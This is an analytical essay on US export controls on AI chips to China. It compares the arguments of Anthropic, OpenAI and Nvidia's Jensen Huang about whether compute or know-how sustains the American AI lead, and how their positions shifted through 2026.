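The paper's best evidence that compute limits Chinese labs comes from the labs' own executives, who have named scarce compute as a chief constraint on better models and blamed the export controls for the shortage. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company said the effect of supplying restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge". Anthropic dismisses the people in China who call the controls futile as mostly officials and state media trying to influence Washington. Executives who want more chips have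 their own reason to complain, but they also know the shortage firsthand because they have to plan training runs around it.

Anthropic also says that most of the improvement in AI over more than a decade has come from using more compute. Even if this is true, it does not show why one developer is ahead of another at a given moment. Compute could account for most of every developer's progress while something else accounts for the gap between them.

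### Compute that finds better methods

Critics of the controls say that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese engineers to invent better methods. Anthropic answers that such methods are "both a function and a multiplier of compute" and cannot replace compute.

The multiplier part is the formula E = C × A, in which better methods (A) multiply whatever compute (C) a developer has. Taken alone, the formula contradicts Anthropic's claim that methods cannot replace compute, because doubling efficiency gives the same result as doubling the number of chips. The claim makes sense only because of the word "function", which means that a developer needs compute to discover better methods.

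Researchers cannot tell in advance which of their ideas will work, so they train small models to find out. Some ideas work in a small model but fail in a large one, so researchers have to repeat the test at a larger scale. A lab with more chips can run more of these experiments. David Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, also counts running more experiments among the advantages of vast amounts of compute.

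A small difference in the rate of discovery compounds. Say two labs start with equal methods, and the one with more chips improves its methods fourfold a year while the other improves threefold. After two years, the first lab's methods are about 1.8 times as efficient as the second's. If it also has 11 times the compute, it has about 20 times the effective compute. Anthropic expects the effect to grow as AI models do more of the research, because a lab needs compute to run those models too.

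If the second lab can copy most of the first lab's methods within a few months, the gap in methods never gets very wide, however many experiments the first lab runs. Compute gives a lasting advantage in know-how only if the leader discovers methods faster than they spread. Amodei himself expected that everyone would soon use DeepSeek's innovations, which suggests that some methods spread quickly, at least when their inventors publish them.

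#### Whether evidence could count against it

The feedback between compute and know-how is plausible, but it makes Anthropic's position hard to test. Anthropic can attribute an American lab's better methods to the compute used in its experiments, and a Chinese lab's success with fewer chips to talent, smuggling, rented chips or copying. It can take a wide gap as evidence that the controls work and a narrow one as a reason to tighten them. Amodei treated DeepSeek's mixture of chips, some legal and some apparently smuggled, as evidence that the controls were working, since otherwise the company would have had only the best ones. This reasoning may be correct, but it means that no one can refute the argument from the size of the lag alone.

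Other observations could test whether compute produces know-how. If it does, labs with more compute for experiments should find more compute multipliers than labs with equally good researchers and fewer chips, including labs in the same country. A lab that loses access to chips should find fewer than before. The size of the effect matters as much as its existence, and Anthropic gives no figure for it. If ten times the experiments made methods improve only slightly faster, the claim would be true but would explain almost none of the lead.

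The November 2026 rule on remote access may provide a better test than any so far. If the rule takes away a large part of the compute that Chinese companies rent and Anthropic's argument is right, the lag should grow within a year or two, and Chinese labs should produce fewer new methods. If the lag stayed at about seven months while Chinese compute clearly fell further behind, that would be strong evidence against the argument. The number of chips would have to be estimated independently of the quality of the models, because otherwise a defender of the argument could always suppose that smuggled chips had made up the difference.

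### What changed during 2026

After Trump approved H200 sales, Amodei said at Davos in January that selling such chips was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). The comparison is stronger than any in his 2025 essay, but it fits poorly with his account of scaling. A few nuclear weapons make a country a nuclear power, whereas additional chips improve a developer's models gradually. In the earlier example, doubling a follower's compute shortens its lag by three to six months. That could be very important if those months are decisive, but it is a different kind of danger.

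In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote in June that US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had been "a major contributor" to the American lead. This claim goes further than calling chips the best thing to control, because it also explains the existing lead. He endorsed the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills and proposed a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and deny them to adversaries. He illustrated the stakes by comparing a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Three years is longer than the largest lead Anthropic had thought possible a month before.

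Amodei's position changed more in September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. In 2025 he had said this would "eventually" help the leader stay ahead. Now he warned that it could outrun people's ability to control the systems, and he wrote that the industry must slow down. Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators the same sort of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

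Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei's plan let democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise those projects might pull ahead. Chip controls therefore gained a second purpose. In the 2025 essay, a longer lead meant a better chance of a commanding American position. In the September essay, it also meant more time to make AI safe. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei asked Washington to block sales to China of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

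The limit may be stricter than it needs to be if Anthropic is right about copying. A follower that gets much of its progress from American models would slow down when the Americans did, as the follower in Gan's example does. The more Chinese labs depend on distillation, the longer American companies could wait without losing their lead. If Chinese labs depend mostly on their own research, the limit is about right, but stopping distillation would add less to the lead.

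By November Amodei wanted to write part of the slowdown into law, and his principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still rejected a halt to AI development and still favored "holding the line on export controls". The speed limits would remove some of the support for his 2025 argument, in which AI that improves AI might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. If American labs are not allowed to run that process at full speed, more of the lead has to come from keeping compute away from China.

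Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, objected that Amodei accepts the eventual need to cooperate with China yet wants to slow China down and widen the American lead, Stan reported. Anthropic had already answered this in May, when it said that safety talks are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large advantage. A weaker party does often have more reason to negotiate, but it may also have more reason to act before the gap widens. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing could move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. Since Taiwan makes most of the chips in question, an attack there would also threaten the American advantage in compute.

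### Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies affect the balance of power, wrote the most detailed reply to *2028*. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, he accuses Anthropic of treating unproven assumptions as articles of faith. He mainly objects to its assumptions about when powerful AI will arrive and how quickly it will have effects. He does not dispute that Chinese labs are short of compute.

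#### Timelines

Ding notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that in May 2026 Anthropic was writing about 2028. Ding, who has followed such forecasts since 2017, calls AI a technology that is "always two years away from being two years away". The timing matters because controls may also push China to build its own advanced chip industry and to rearrange its supply chains so that later controls have no effect. Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, these drawbacks matter more and the benefits of controls matter less.

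The forecast moved by a year at most, less than he suggests. Anthropic wrote that it expected transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with arrival in 2027. In June Amodei said that one or two more years of the scaling laws would probably be enough, which points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. If the forecast were always two years away, it would have moved by almost a year and a half between January 2025 and June 2026.

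A reader of Ding's newsletter gave a stronger reply, that Ding hardly considers whether AI could improve massively in a short time through recursive self-improvement. Ding does mention the possibility, but only briefly. Since he wrote, Amodei has reported that this process is starting across the industry. Past forecasts that came too early are weaker evidence against a new one if the mechanism behind it is already at work.

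Even so, Ding is right that the merits of the policy depend on when powerful AI arrives. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to arrive in two years or in twelve has to weigh a large benefit in the first case against the growth of a Chinese chip industry in the second. *2028* offers little help with that comparison because both of its scenarios take place in the same year.

#### Diffusion

Anthropic claims that a government with a newly capable model could put it into military use "in weeks, not years". Ding counters that general-purpose technologies, which can change most parts of an economy, spread slowly in the more than ten cases he examined. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform armed forces, and it mainly changed their communication, transport and logistics rather than giving them new weapons. He sees early signs of the same slow spread in AI. When three engineers at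 OpenAI built a product without writing any code by hand, they had to reorganise their work, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output. A whole economy or army would have much more to reorganise.

The best reply is that some important uses of AI do not require society to change. Anthropic reported that the developers of the Firefox browser, with access to Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An intelligence agency that already employs hackers could presumably adopt such a model just as quickly. AI research is an even better example, because only a few companies do it at the frontier and they already use their own models in their work. The feedback that Anthropic expects could therefore run its course before AI had spread far through the economy.

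This reply applies to software, but much less to drones, factories and supply lines, on which many of Anthropic's military examples depend. Even in cybersecurity, Ding doubts that attackers will gain more than defenders, and the Firefox case is an example of defence.

#### Whether China would adopt AI faster

Amodei considered a bipolar world dangerous partly because he expected China to make better military use of equally good models. Ding thinks China's record suggests the opposite. China has strong cloud-computing companies, but its businesses adopt cloud services at half the American rate, and he has found the Chinese military much less efficient than the American one at using technology, facilities and staff that it could share with civilian industry.

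Chhabra's figures on factories and shipyards support Amodei here, and the use of cloud services may be a poor guide to how a state would use AI in a military build-up. The two kinds of evidence partly measure different things, since a country can be slow to adopt business software and very quick to build ships. If Ding is right, the United States would still lead in using AI even if both sides had equally good models, so a shorter lead would be less alarming than Anthropic believes.

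Chips still matter if adoption is slow, because a country needs compute to run AI in its companies, hospitals and armed forces as well as to train the models. Chip controls could slow the spread of AI within China for as long as the shortage lasted, even if Chinese labs matched the best American models. Ding's objection about costs would apply to this benefit too, because China can learn to make its own chips during a decade of slow adoption.

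## OpenAI's support for controls and its doubts about them

OpenAI has asked the US government for strict controls on chip sales to China, but they are not central to its plan for staying ahead. It wants the United States to stay ahead by building more data centres and power plants, denying China advanced chips, stopping rivals from copying American models' outputs, and getting most of the world to use American AI. How much it stresses each of these depends on the year and the audience. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has also publicly doubted that chip controls work.

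### What OpenAI asked for in March 2025

OpenAI set out its position on export controls most fully in its response to the White House science office's request for ideas for an AI action plan. Chris Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that DeepSeek's success showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He wanted strict controls on China to continue, including those on advanced chips. He also suggested extending them to the chips needed for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model practises on problems), and to components for making AI chips and data centres.

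That would have tightened the controls considerably, because Nvidia did not yet need a licence to sell the H20 to China. OpenAI was therefore asking for roughly what Anthropic wanted on sales to China.

The two companies disagreed about the other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, then two months old, sorted countries into three tiers. Most were in Tier 2, which capped the number of chips they could import, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. A cap could rise if providers met security standards or if a government reached an agreement with Washington. OpenAI proposed keeping the tiers, ending the country caps and moving many more countries into Tier 1. Only countries with a record of letting restricted chips leak to China would have stayed in Tier 2.

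The following month, Anthropic told the Commerce Department that it "strongly supports" the rule. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it asked the administration to keep and strengthen the rule. Google worried about "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies, according to the legal forum Just Security. OpenAI's position was somewhere between the two.

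Lehane argued for moving countries up so that more of them would adopt American AI. Borrowing from marketing, he called the whole world except China and its few allies the "total addressable market" and the countries that would prefer to build on American AI the "serviceable addressable market." He wanted the government to win over as many of these countries as possible and to coordinate a global ban on Huawei's chips. On this view, a country leads partly because others depend on its systems, so Washington should export chips widely as well as withhold them from China.

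When the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, it removed the caps OpenAI objected to, but also the tiers it favoured. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips probably violated US export controls, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The warning was close to the ban OpenAI had proposed.

### More compute at home

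OpenAI's other documents are mainly about how much compute the United States has. The company told a congressional working group on energy that "infrastructure is destiny," according to Nextgov/FCW's *Inside OpenAI’s wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025). In a letter to the White House science office that October, OpenAI (2025) said that keeping the lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy. Chhabra gave the Senate a similar list two months later, but he singled out compute.

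In May 2026 Lehane (2026) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress that compute was "the most critical resource for a nation to determine its own future". He asked for a dedicated government supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff, which he compared to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. His example was a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was already in place when researchers there wanted to run OpenAI's o3 model for national security work. He did not mention export controls. The compute he asked for was for running models for government agencies, so it would help the United States use its lead more than extend it.

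Doubling the leader's compute lengthens the lag as much as halving the follower's. If American developers double their compute, they reach each new ability sooner, but a Chinese developer that works independently still reaches it on the same date as before. Denying China chips delays that date. A government that mainly wants its companies to stay ahead could choose either policy, but one that fears China gaining a particular ability needs to deny it chips.

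OpenAI's account of scaling implies that compute is valuable but has steeply diminishing returns. Lehane told the White House that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds one step of equal size. A developer with an eleventh of the leader's resources is about one step behind, whether the leader spends $1 billion or $100 billion, and halving a follower's resources sets it back only 0.3 of a step. These differences could still be very important, because OpenAI also believes that the value of each further step grows faster than exponentially.

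These documents make it hard to infer which resource OpenAI considers decisive, because the one it stresses tends to match the policy under discussion. In the part of the March submission about copyright, Lehane wrote that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on all available data and American ones could not. OpenAI stressed infrastructure to the energy group, and compute when it requested government compute. All three could be necessary, but then none of them alone explains the lead. OpenAI's interest in building has at least been steady. In November 2026 Lehane compared support for a moratorium on data centres to the 2002 vote for the Iraq war, according to *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026).

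### What Altman said in August 2025

Altman gave his best-known opinion of chip controls at an on-the-record dinner with reporters in San Francisco on 14 August 2025, according to *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China* (Buntz, 2025). That month the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. A reporter asked whether it would be reassuring if fewer GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, were reaching China.

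"My instinct is that doesn't work," Altman replied, according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio (2025). "You can export-control one thing, but maybe not the right thing," he said, adding that "maybe people build fabs [chip factories] or find other workarounds". He said he would love an easy solution but thought this was hard.

Altman's answer contains two separate doubts. If people build fabs or find workarounds, China gets its compute anyway, and the controls fail even if compute is decisive. If chips are "not the right thing", the controls could keep them out of China and still not preserve the lead. Altman didn't say which doubt mattered more to him. He did say that research and products were also part of the competition, and that China could probably build inference capacity faster. China can build power plants faster, but inference capacity also needs chips, so his prediction can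 be right only if many chips get past the controls or Chinese chips are good enough.

Tom's Hardware compared Altman's remarks with Jensen Huang's criticism of the controls, but the two are only partly alike. Huang argues that the controls damage the United States, while Altman said that they might not achieve much.

### Whether the filings and the doubts are consistent

OpenAI can support chip controls even if Altman, its chief executive, does not expect them to succeed by themselves. It only has to think that they do more good than harm. Altman was answering a different question, whether a smaller flow of chips would reassure him.

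OpenAI's own figures show how it could support export controls and still have doubts about them. Lehane wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, a follower that loses half its chips can, after 3.6 months, run as many copies of a given model as it could before. One with an eleventh of the leader's chips can match the leader's original scale after 12.5 months. Someone could want that delay and still worry about China. The real delay might be longer, because some of the fall in cost comes from better chips, which the controls would keep out of China.

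Altman's remark about fabs even supports part of the March submission. If China responds to chip controls by making its own chips, Washington has a reason to restrict the components needed to make them, as Lehane suggested.

Taken literally, though, "doesn't work" contradicts the submission. Extending the controls to inference chips would be pointless if keeping chips out achieved nothing, and Lehane expressed no such doubt. Altman twice called his view an instinct, which suggests an unprepared answer more than a change of policy. Most likely, OpenAI supports the controls without much conviction. A company with that attitude would back them when support was easy and go quiet when it became difficult, which is roughly what OpenAI did in 2026.

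### The February 2026 memo on copying

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of distillation and of trying to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees using third-party routers to hide the source of their requests, and that employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically, according to The News. OpenAI made the memo public, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank.

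The memo rests on the belief that competitors can gain know-how from a model's outputs. If so, OpenAI could have far more compute than DeepSeek and still lose part of its lead every time it sold access to a better model. However, evidence that DeepSeek evaded restrictions does not show how much the copying helped, because a lab that collects millions of outputs might gain a little or a lot.

Protecting outputs also conflicts somewhat with worldwide adoption, because serving more countries and resellers gives Chinese labs more routes to OpenAI's models. Open-weight models make outputs even harder to protect, since a rival can download one and collect its outputs unnoticed on its own computers. Lehane wanted American open models to be easy to get abroad, and in July 2026 OpenAI signed a letter with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according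 to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. OpenAI can reasonably object to someone copying a closed model and still defend publishing others, but each American open model gives labs that are behind something to learn from.

### Silence and return in 2026

OpenAI has said little in public about the sale of H200s to China, whereas Amodei condemned such sales at Davos. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. That is almost nine times as many chips as in the training example at the start.

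In the federal framework it proposed in June, OpenAI included only one line on export controls, asking the government to "strengthen export controls" without naming China, as Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*. In July Altman was still describing AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states, according to Stan's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (2026). That language fits a policy of spreading American AI at least as well as one of denying chips.

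Altman returned to the subject in an interview with Politico, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026) summarised in Chinese in October. According to the summary, he said that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best model. He objected to an approach to chip controls that would benefit only Americans, and argued that restricting hardware could not solve the long-term problem because model weights can be sent over a network.

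The point about weights is correct but limited, because a company that steals a model still needs chips to run it widely. Altman was much more confident about the size of the lead than Lehane had been in March 2025. An advocate of controls could take that lead as a sign that the controls work.

On 20 October Politico reported that OpenAI had stopped pushing for the controls, just as the controls' supporters in Congress were counting on its help with the defence bill. One congressional aide called OpenAI's position "a bit more fuzzy", Stan reported, and a lobbyist said there was "no appetite to challenge the president at this moment". OpenAI may also have stopped because it depends on Nvidia. Fear of the president did not silence everyone on the right. In August American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action had urged House leaders to pass the three bills, according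 to Chalfant (2026) in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*.

OpenAI had changed its position again by 13 November, when *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company now supported the push in Congress. In the intervening 24 days, the Nvidia scandal had broken, the Democrats had won both chambers and Huang had resigned. The scandal added to suspicions that restricted chips were reaching China, which is a reason to want better enforcement, but it gave no new information about whether compute or know-how produces a lead. The change is therefore better evidence of how difficult it was to support the bills than of what OpenAI believes about AI. OpenAI has said little about the rule on remote access that followed three days later.

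### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

Anthropic and OpenAI both call compute the most important resource, but Anthropic is chiefly concerned with how much China has, and OpenAI with how much the United States has. OpenAI's main filings include neither a forecast like Anthropic's of a one-to-two-year lead nor Anthropic's argument that compute produces better methods.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ more about enforcement. Anthropic treats smuggling and rented chips as loopholes to close, whereas Altman gave workarounds as a reason to doubt the whole approach. OpenAI's filings are less pessimistic than his remarks. Lehane proposed that government and industry develop security mechanisms built into chips, which is close to the aim of the Chip Security Act. But neither Lehane nor Altman estimated how many chips the controls would keep out, and Altman's general remark about workarounds does not answer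 Amodei's argument that smuggling cannot supply millions of chips.

Both companies take copying seriously. In the same month as OpenAI's memo, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting abilities from Claude, according to Just Security. But copying plays a larger part in Anthropic's theory of leads, because its forecast of a longer lead assumes that distillation stops. OpenAI's emphasis on copying came later. It had raised the problem privately soon after DeepSeek released R1, but its March 2025 submission warned of stolen weights and chip designs and did not mention distillation. If copying explains much of China's progress, that submission left out one of the main ways the American lead was shrinking.

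## Nvidia's argument that Chinese rivals are close behind

Nvidia wants to sell China chips that Anthropic and OpenAI have asked Washington to withhold. Jensen Huang has defended such sales with four claims:

- China is just behind the United States in AI, or may even win.
- Much of the world's AI talent is Chinese.
- The chip controls have failed.
- The United States leads when the world builds on American chips and software.

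Nvidia's claims about how close Chinese rivals are and about talent mainly concern know-how, while its claim about American chips and software concerns markets. When Huang says the controls failed, he sometimes means that Chinese AI kept improving and sometimes that Nvidia lost customers.

### What "close" refers to

In September 2025 Huang said on the BG2 podcast that China was "nanoseconds behind". PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says the US needs to go compete on AI chips* interpreted this as referring to both AI technology and chipmaking. On 5 November he went further, telling the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). He complained that American states might produce 50 new regulations, while Beijing was subsidising electricity for companies that used Chinese chips. Later that day he said in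 a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI" and that America had to win "by racing ahead and winning developers worldwide".

The forecast was mostly about the conditions for building and using AI rather than the quality of Chinese models. *Is China about to win the AI race* (Nolan, 2025) lists Western cynicism, export restrictions and China's energy supply as reasons for the forecast, and *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025) adds Chinese research talent. Cheap electricity is an odd reason to sell China chips, because a country with spare power can put extra chips to use.

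Four weeks later, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Huang called his forecast "a very good headline" that had left out the qualifications. He then compared the two countries on each layer of what he calls a five-layer cake (CSIS, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, 2025).

| Layer | Huang's comparison, 3 December 2025 | Country he put ahead |
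|---|---|---|
| Energy | China has twice as much | China |
| Chips | America is "generations ahead" | United States |
| Infrastructure | A new American data centre takes about three years, and China builds far faster | China |
| Models | The best American models are about six months ahead, but China is "way ahead" on open-source ones | United States at the frontier, China in open models |
| Applications | About 80% of Chinese people would expect AI to do more good than harm, and Americans the reverse | China, potentially |

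In this comparison, the two countries are close only in their best models. Huang put China ahead in energy and construction, and the United States far ahead in chips. His claim about chips contradicts his podcast remark as PC Gamer understood it. Either view of chips can support sales to China, because selling old American chips looks safe if Chinese chips are far behind, and withholding American chips looks pointless if Chinese chips are close.

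Huang's estimate of six months is close to Epoch AI's average of seven and consistent with the "several months" in Anthropic's *2028*. He and Anthropic therefore hardly disagree about how far Chinese models lag, but they do disagree about how much the lag matters. Anthropic thinks several months could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself, whereas Huang dismisses the same gap as nanoseconds.

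Taken at face value, Huang's figures also imply that Chinese methods are far more efficient than American ones. In April 2026 he told Patel that the United States had 100 times as much compute as anywhere else. If methods were equally good and effective compute grew sixteenfold a year, a hundredfold gap would put China about 20 months behind. A six-month lag corresponds to a fourfold gap, so Chinese methods would have to be 25 times as efficient as American ones. More likely, Huang's ratio is too high or copying has closed much of the gap. Patel had put the ratio at ten, which would still require Chinese methods to be 2.5 times as efficient.

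Patel asked Huang about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. Huang replied that "an extraordinary company" had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of compute, and that China had such compute in abundance. If Huang was right, Chinese labs lacked a comparable model at the time because they lacked Anthropic's methods, not chips.

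### Half of the world's AI researchers

Yet Huang and Nvidia also describe know-how as China's great strength. On 30 April 2025, in its published response to the AI Diffusion Rule, Anthropic mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in false baby bumps and packed them with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed these stories as "tall tales" the next day. The spokesperson said that China had half of the world's AI researchers, with capable experts at every layer of the technology, and that America could not "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI".

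Huang has since worded the figure in several ways. At CSIS he said that 50% of the world's AI researchers "are Chinese". He told Patel that China has 50% of the researchers, that 50% of AI developers "are in China", and that most researchers at the AI labs, apparently including the American labs, are Chinese. If the 50% counts people by origin, it includes some who help to explain the American lead, because a Chinese citizen who works at Anthropic adds to American know-how. A count of developers could also include programmers who build apps with existing models, who may add nothing to the frontier.

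Huang's other evidence has a similar weakness. He told the CSIS audience that about nine of the ten top science and technology schools were in China and that China had published 70% of the previous year's AI patents. Those figures measure how much research China does, but a country can publish many patents without training the best model.

The talent claim also fits badly with Huang's conclusion. He told Patel that most advances in AI came from algorithms, and he called China's army of researchers its "fundamental advantage". A country with the advantage in the most important resource ought to be ahead, but Huang says China is behind. Something else must be holding it back, and chips are the obvious candidate. Huang partly conceded this when he said Chinese researchers devise extremely smart algorithms because "they're limited in compute". Patel drew the opposite policy lesson, arguing that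 good researchers make extra chips more dangerous because compute makes researchers productive.

Huang argued that algorithms matter more than hardware because chips now improve about 25% a year under Moore's law, while computer scientists can still make algorithms ten times better. At 25% a year, chips would take about ten years to improve tenfold, but developers have increased their compute much faster by buying more chips. Huang says China can do the same by using four or ten times as many slow chips.

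### Failure in sales and failure in AI

In May 2025, Huang told reporters at Computex, a trade fair in Taipei, that the export controls were "a failure" and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. A week later he complained on an earnings call that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to US industry", according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia would lose these sales even if the controls worked perfectly, because their purpose is to stop Chinese companies from buying American chips. In October he made a broader claim, telling Citadel Securities that what harms China can harm the United States even more, as Ma (2025) reported.

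At CSIS, Huang said people had predicted that China's AI industry would fall behind without American companies, and that this "absolutely has not happened". His evidence was that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year, but a chip industry can grow quickly, perhaps even because of the controls, while AI labs in the same country remain short of chips. Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, thinks the controls are holding back Chinese AI.

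Much of Huang's disagreement with Patel was about whether there is a threshold for how much compute matters. Patel argued that more compute would let American labs reach dangerous abilities first and give companies time to fix their software. Huang said that this could work only if China had no compute, and that China had already passed "that threshold and beyond". Patel replied that he was not assuming a threshold. He said that any extra compute lets a lab train a better model or run more copies of it, and that a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang then asked him to acknowledge that any extra sale helps the American technology industry.

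Huang could be right that China has enough chips to reach one fixed ability, such as finding a certain kind of security flaw. Patel's argument fits a continuing contest better, because both sides keep training new models and extra compute affects the gap between them.

### From CUDA to a global standard

Huang's case for selling to China depends most on software developers. Nvidia's CUDA software lets them use its chips for work other than graphics, and Nvidia has added hundreds of libraries for language, images, robotics and various sciences. A programmer training a model can therefore use ready-made routines that Nvidia has made fast on its own chips.

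*But China?* (O'Byrne, 2026) explains that switching away from CUDA is slow and expensive, even when other chips exist, because a generation of researchers learned on it. To move a model to a different chip, engineers have to replace the routines written for Nvidia's hardware, tune the new ones and check that the results are still correct. Huang compares CUDA to x86 and ARM, the processor designs in most personal computers and phones, which have lasted for decades partly because so much software is written for them.

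Developers then bring in customers. A company in the Middle East that downloads an open-weight model will probably prefer the chips on which it runs best without extra work. Its purchase gives other developers a reason to write for the same chips. Chinese developers publish many of the best open models, and if they tune those models for Huawei's chips, buyers in other countries have a reason to choose Huawei. That is why Huang told Patel it would be "a horrible outcome" if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei first.

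A platform that enough people use can become a standard. Huang's precedent is 5G, the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier. He said at CSIS that Huawei had a billion phone users at home to itself, which let it grow large before it exported its equipment to countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. On 1 December 2026 he told two House committees that America must not repeat its 5G mistake and "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). In October 2025 he had said that the United States could win the AI race if the world, including China, ran on Nvidia's systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says China is Going to Win AI Race*.

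### Whether the platform decides who has the best model

This plausibly explains how Nvidia keeps its customers, but the United States could lead in chips and still fall behind in models. Patel asked Huang to imagine that a Chinese company reached Mythos's abilities first and used them to find the flaws in American software, all on Nvidia hardware. Huang answered, "It's not good."

The best developers are also the least tied to one platform. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang replied that models don't run better on other chips and that switching takes a lot of work. Both can be right, because much of the work of switching is the same whether a company uses a hundred chips or a million. A large lab can take on that work, but a hospital or a small start-up often can't. Huang's argument therefore applies much better to AI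 adoption than to frontier development.

Even his 5G example supports keeping the layers separate, because most of the world's smartphones run Google's Android or Apple's iOS, regardless of which company built the local network.

Losing Chinese developers might still hurt American models indirectly. Nvidia uses its revenue to design better chips, which American labs are usually first to buy, and Chinese programmers who work with CUDA write code that Americans can use too. But licensed H200 sales to China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to EconoTimes, so they can't have paid for much research. American labs can also read about a new Chinese method no matter which chips its inventors used.

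If Chinese developers find it hard to leave CUDA, the controls work better in the short run, because losing Nvidia's chips should set those developers back for as long as the switch takes. Selling them chips will not keep them loyal if they can leave easily. Huang's best answer is that developers who have made a painful switch are unlikely to come back later. So his argument, like Ding's, is stronger if powerful AI is far off. When Patel said that the next few years were critical, Huang answered that the world's models should then be built on American technology during those years. He did not explain how that would stop a Chinese lab from using such models in an attack, and conceded that there was "no guarantee either way".

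Beijing may not allow the dependence to form, and it has already held back H200s that Washington had licensed. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that America could not get the Chinese "addicted" to its chips, because they would develop their own industry "one way or another", AsiaOne reported. Patel made a similar point, that Teslas and iPhones sold well in China but strong Chinese competitors still emerged. Huang said computing was different because drivers can change car brands more easily than developers can change chips. His argument holds when developers choose their own chips, but less so when the Chinese government decides which ones they use.

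### The testimony of December 2026

Huang's written testimony of 3 December to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), sets out three principles. The first is that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology. The second is that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first and have "more of them than any other country". The third is that open models are important to its "freedom to innovate", partly because they help researchers examine AI and make it safer.

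Huang's testimony is more cautious than his earlier arguments. He left out the claims that China is nanoseconds behind, that it has half of the researchers and that the controls failed. He also did not directly ask the senators to allow sales to China. According to AsiaOne, he had told the House committees two days earlier that a ban on all chip sales would push China to expand its own industry, but also that national security required some limits. He wanted American companies to compete "within those boundaries", which leaves open where the boundaries should be.

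Huang concedes that compute matters when he asks for America to have more of the best chips than any other country. If methods decided everything, it would make little difference which country had more chips. He offered the principles as guidance on how America can win the AI race, and he called winning imperative for national security as well as prosperity, so his case for extra chips is not only the economic one of serving more customers. He had already told Patel in April that America should "always have more", so he did not change his mind under pressure from the Senate.

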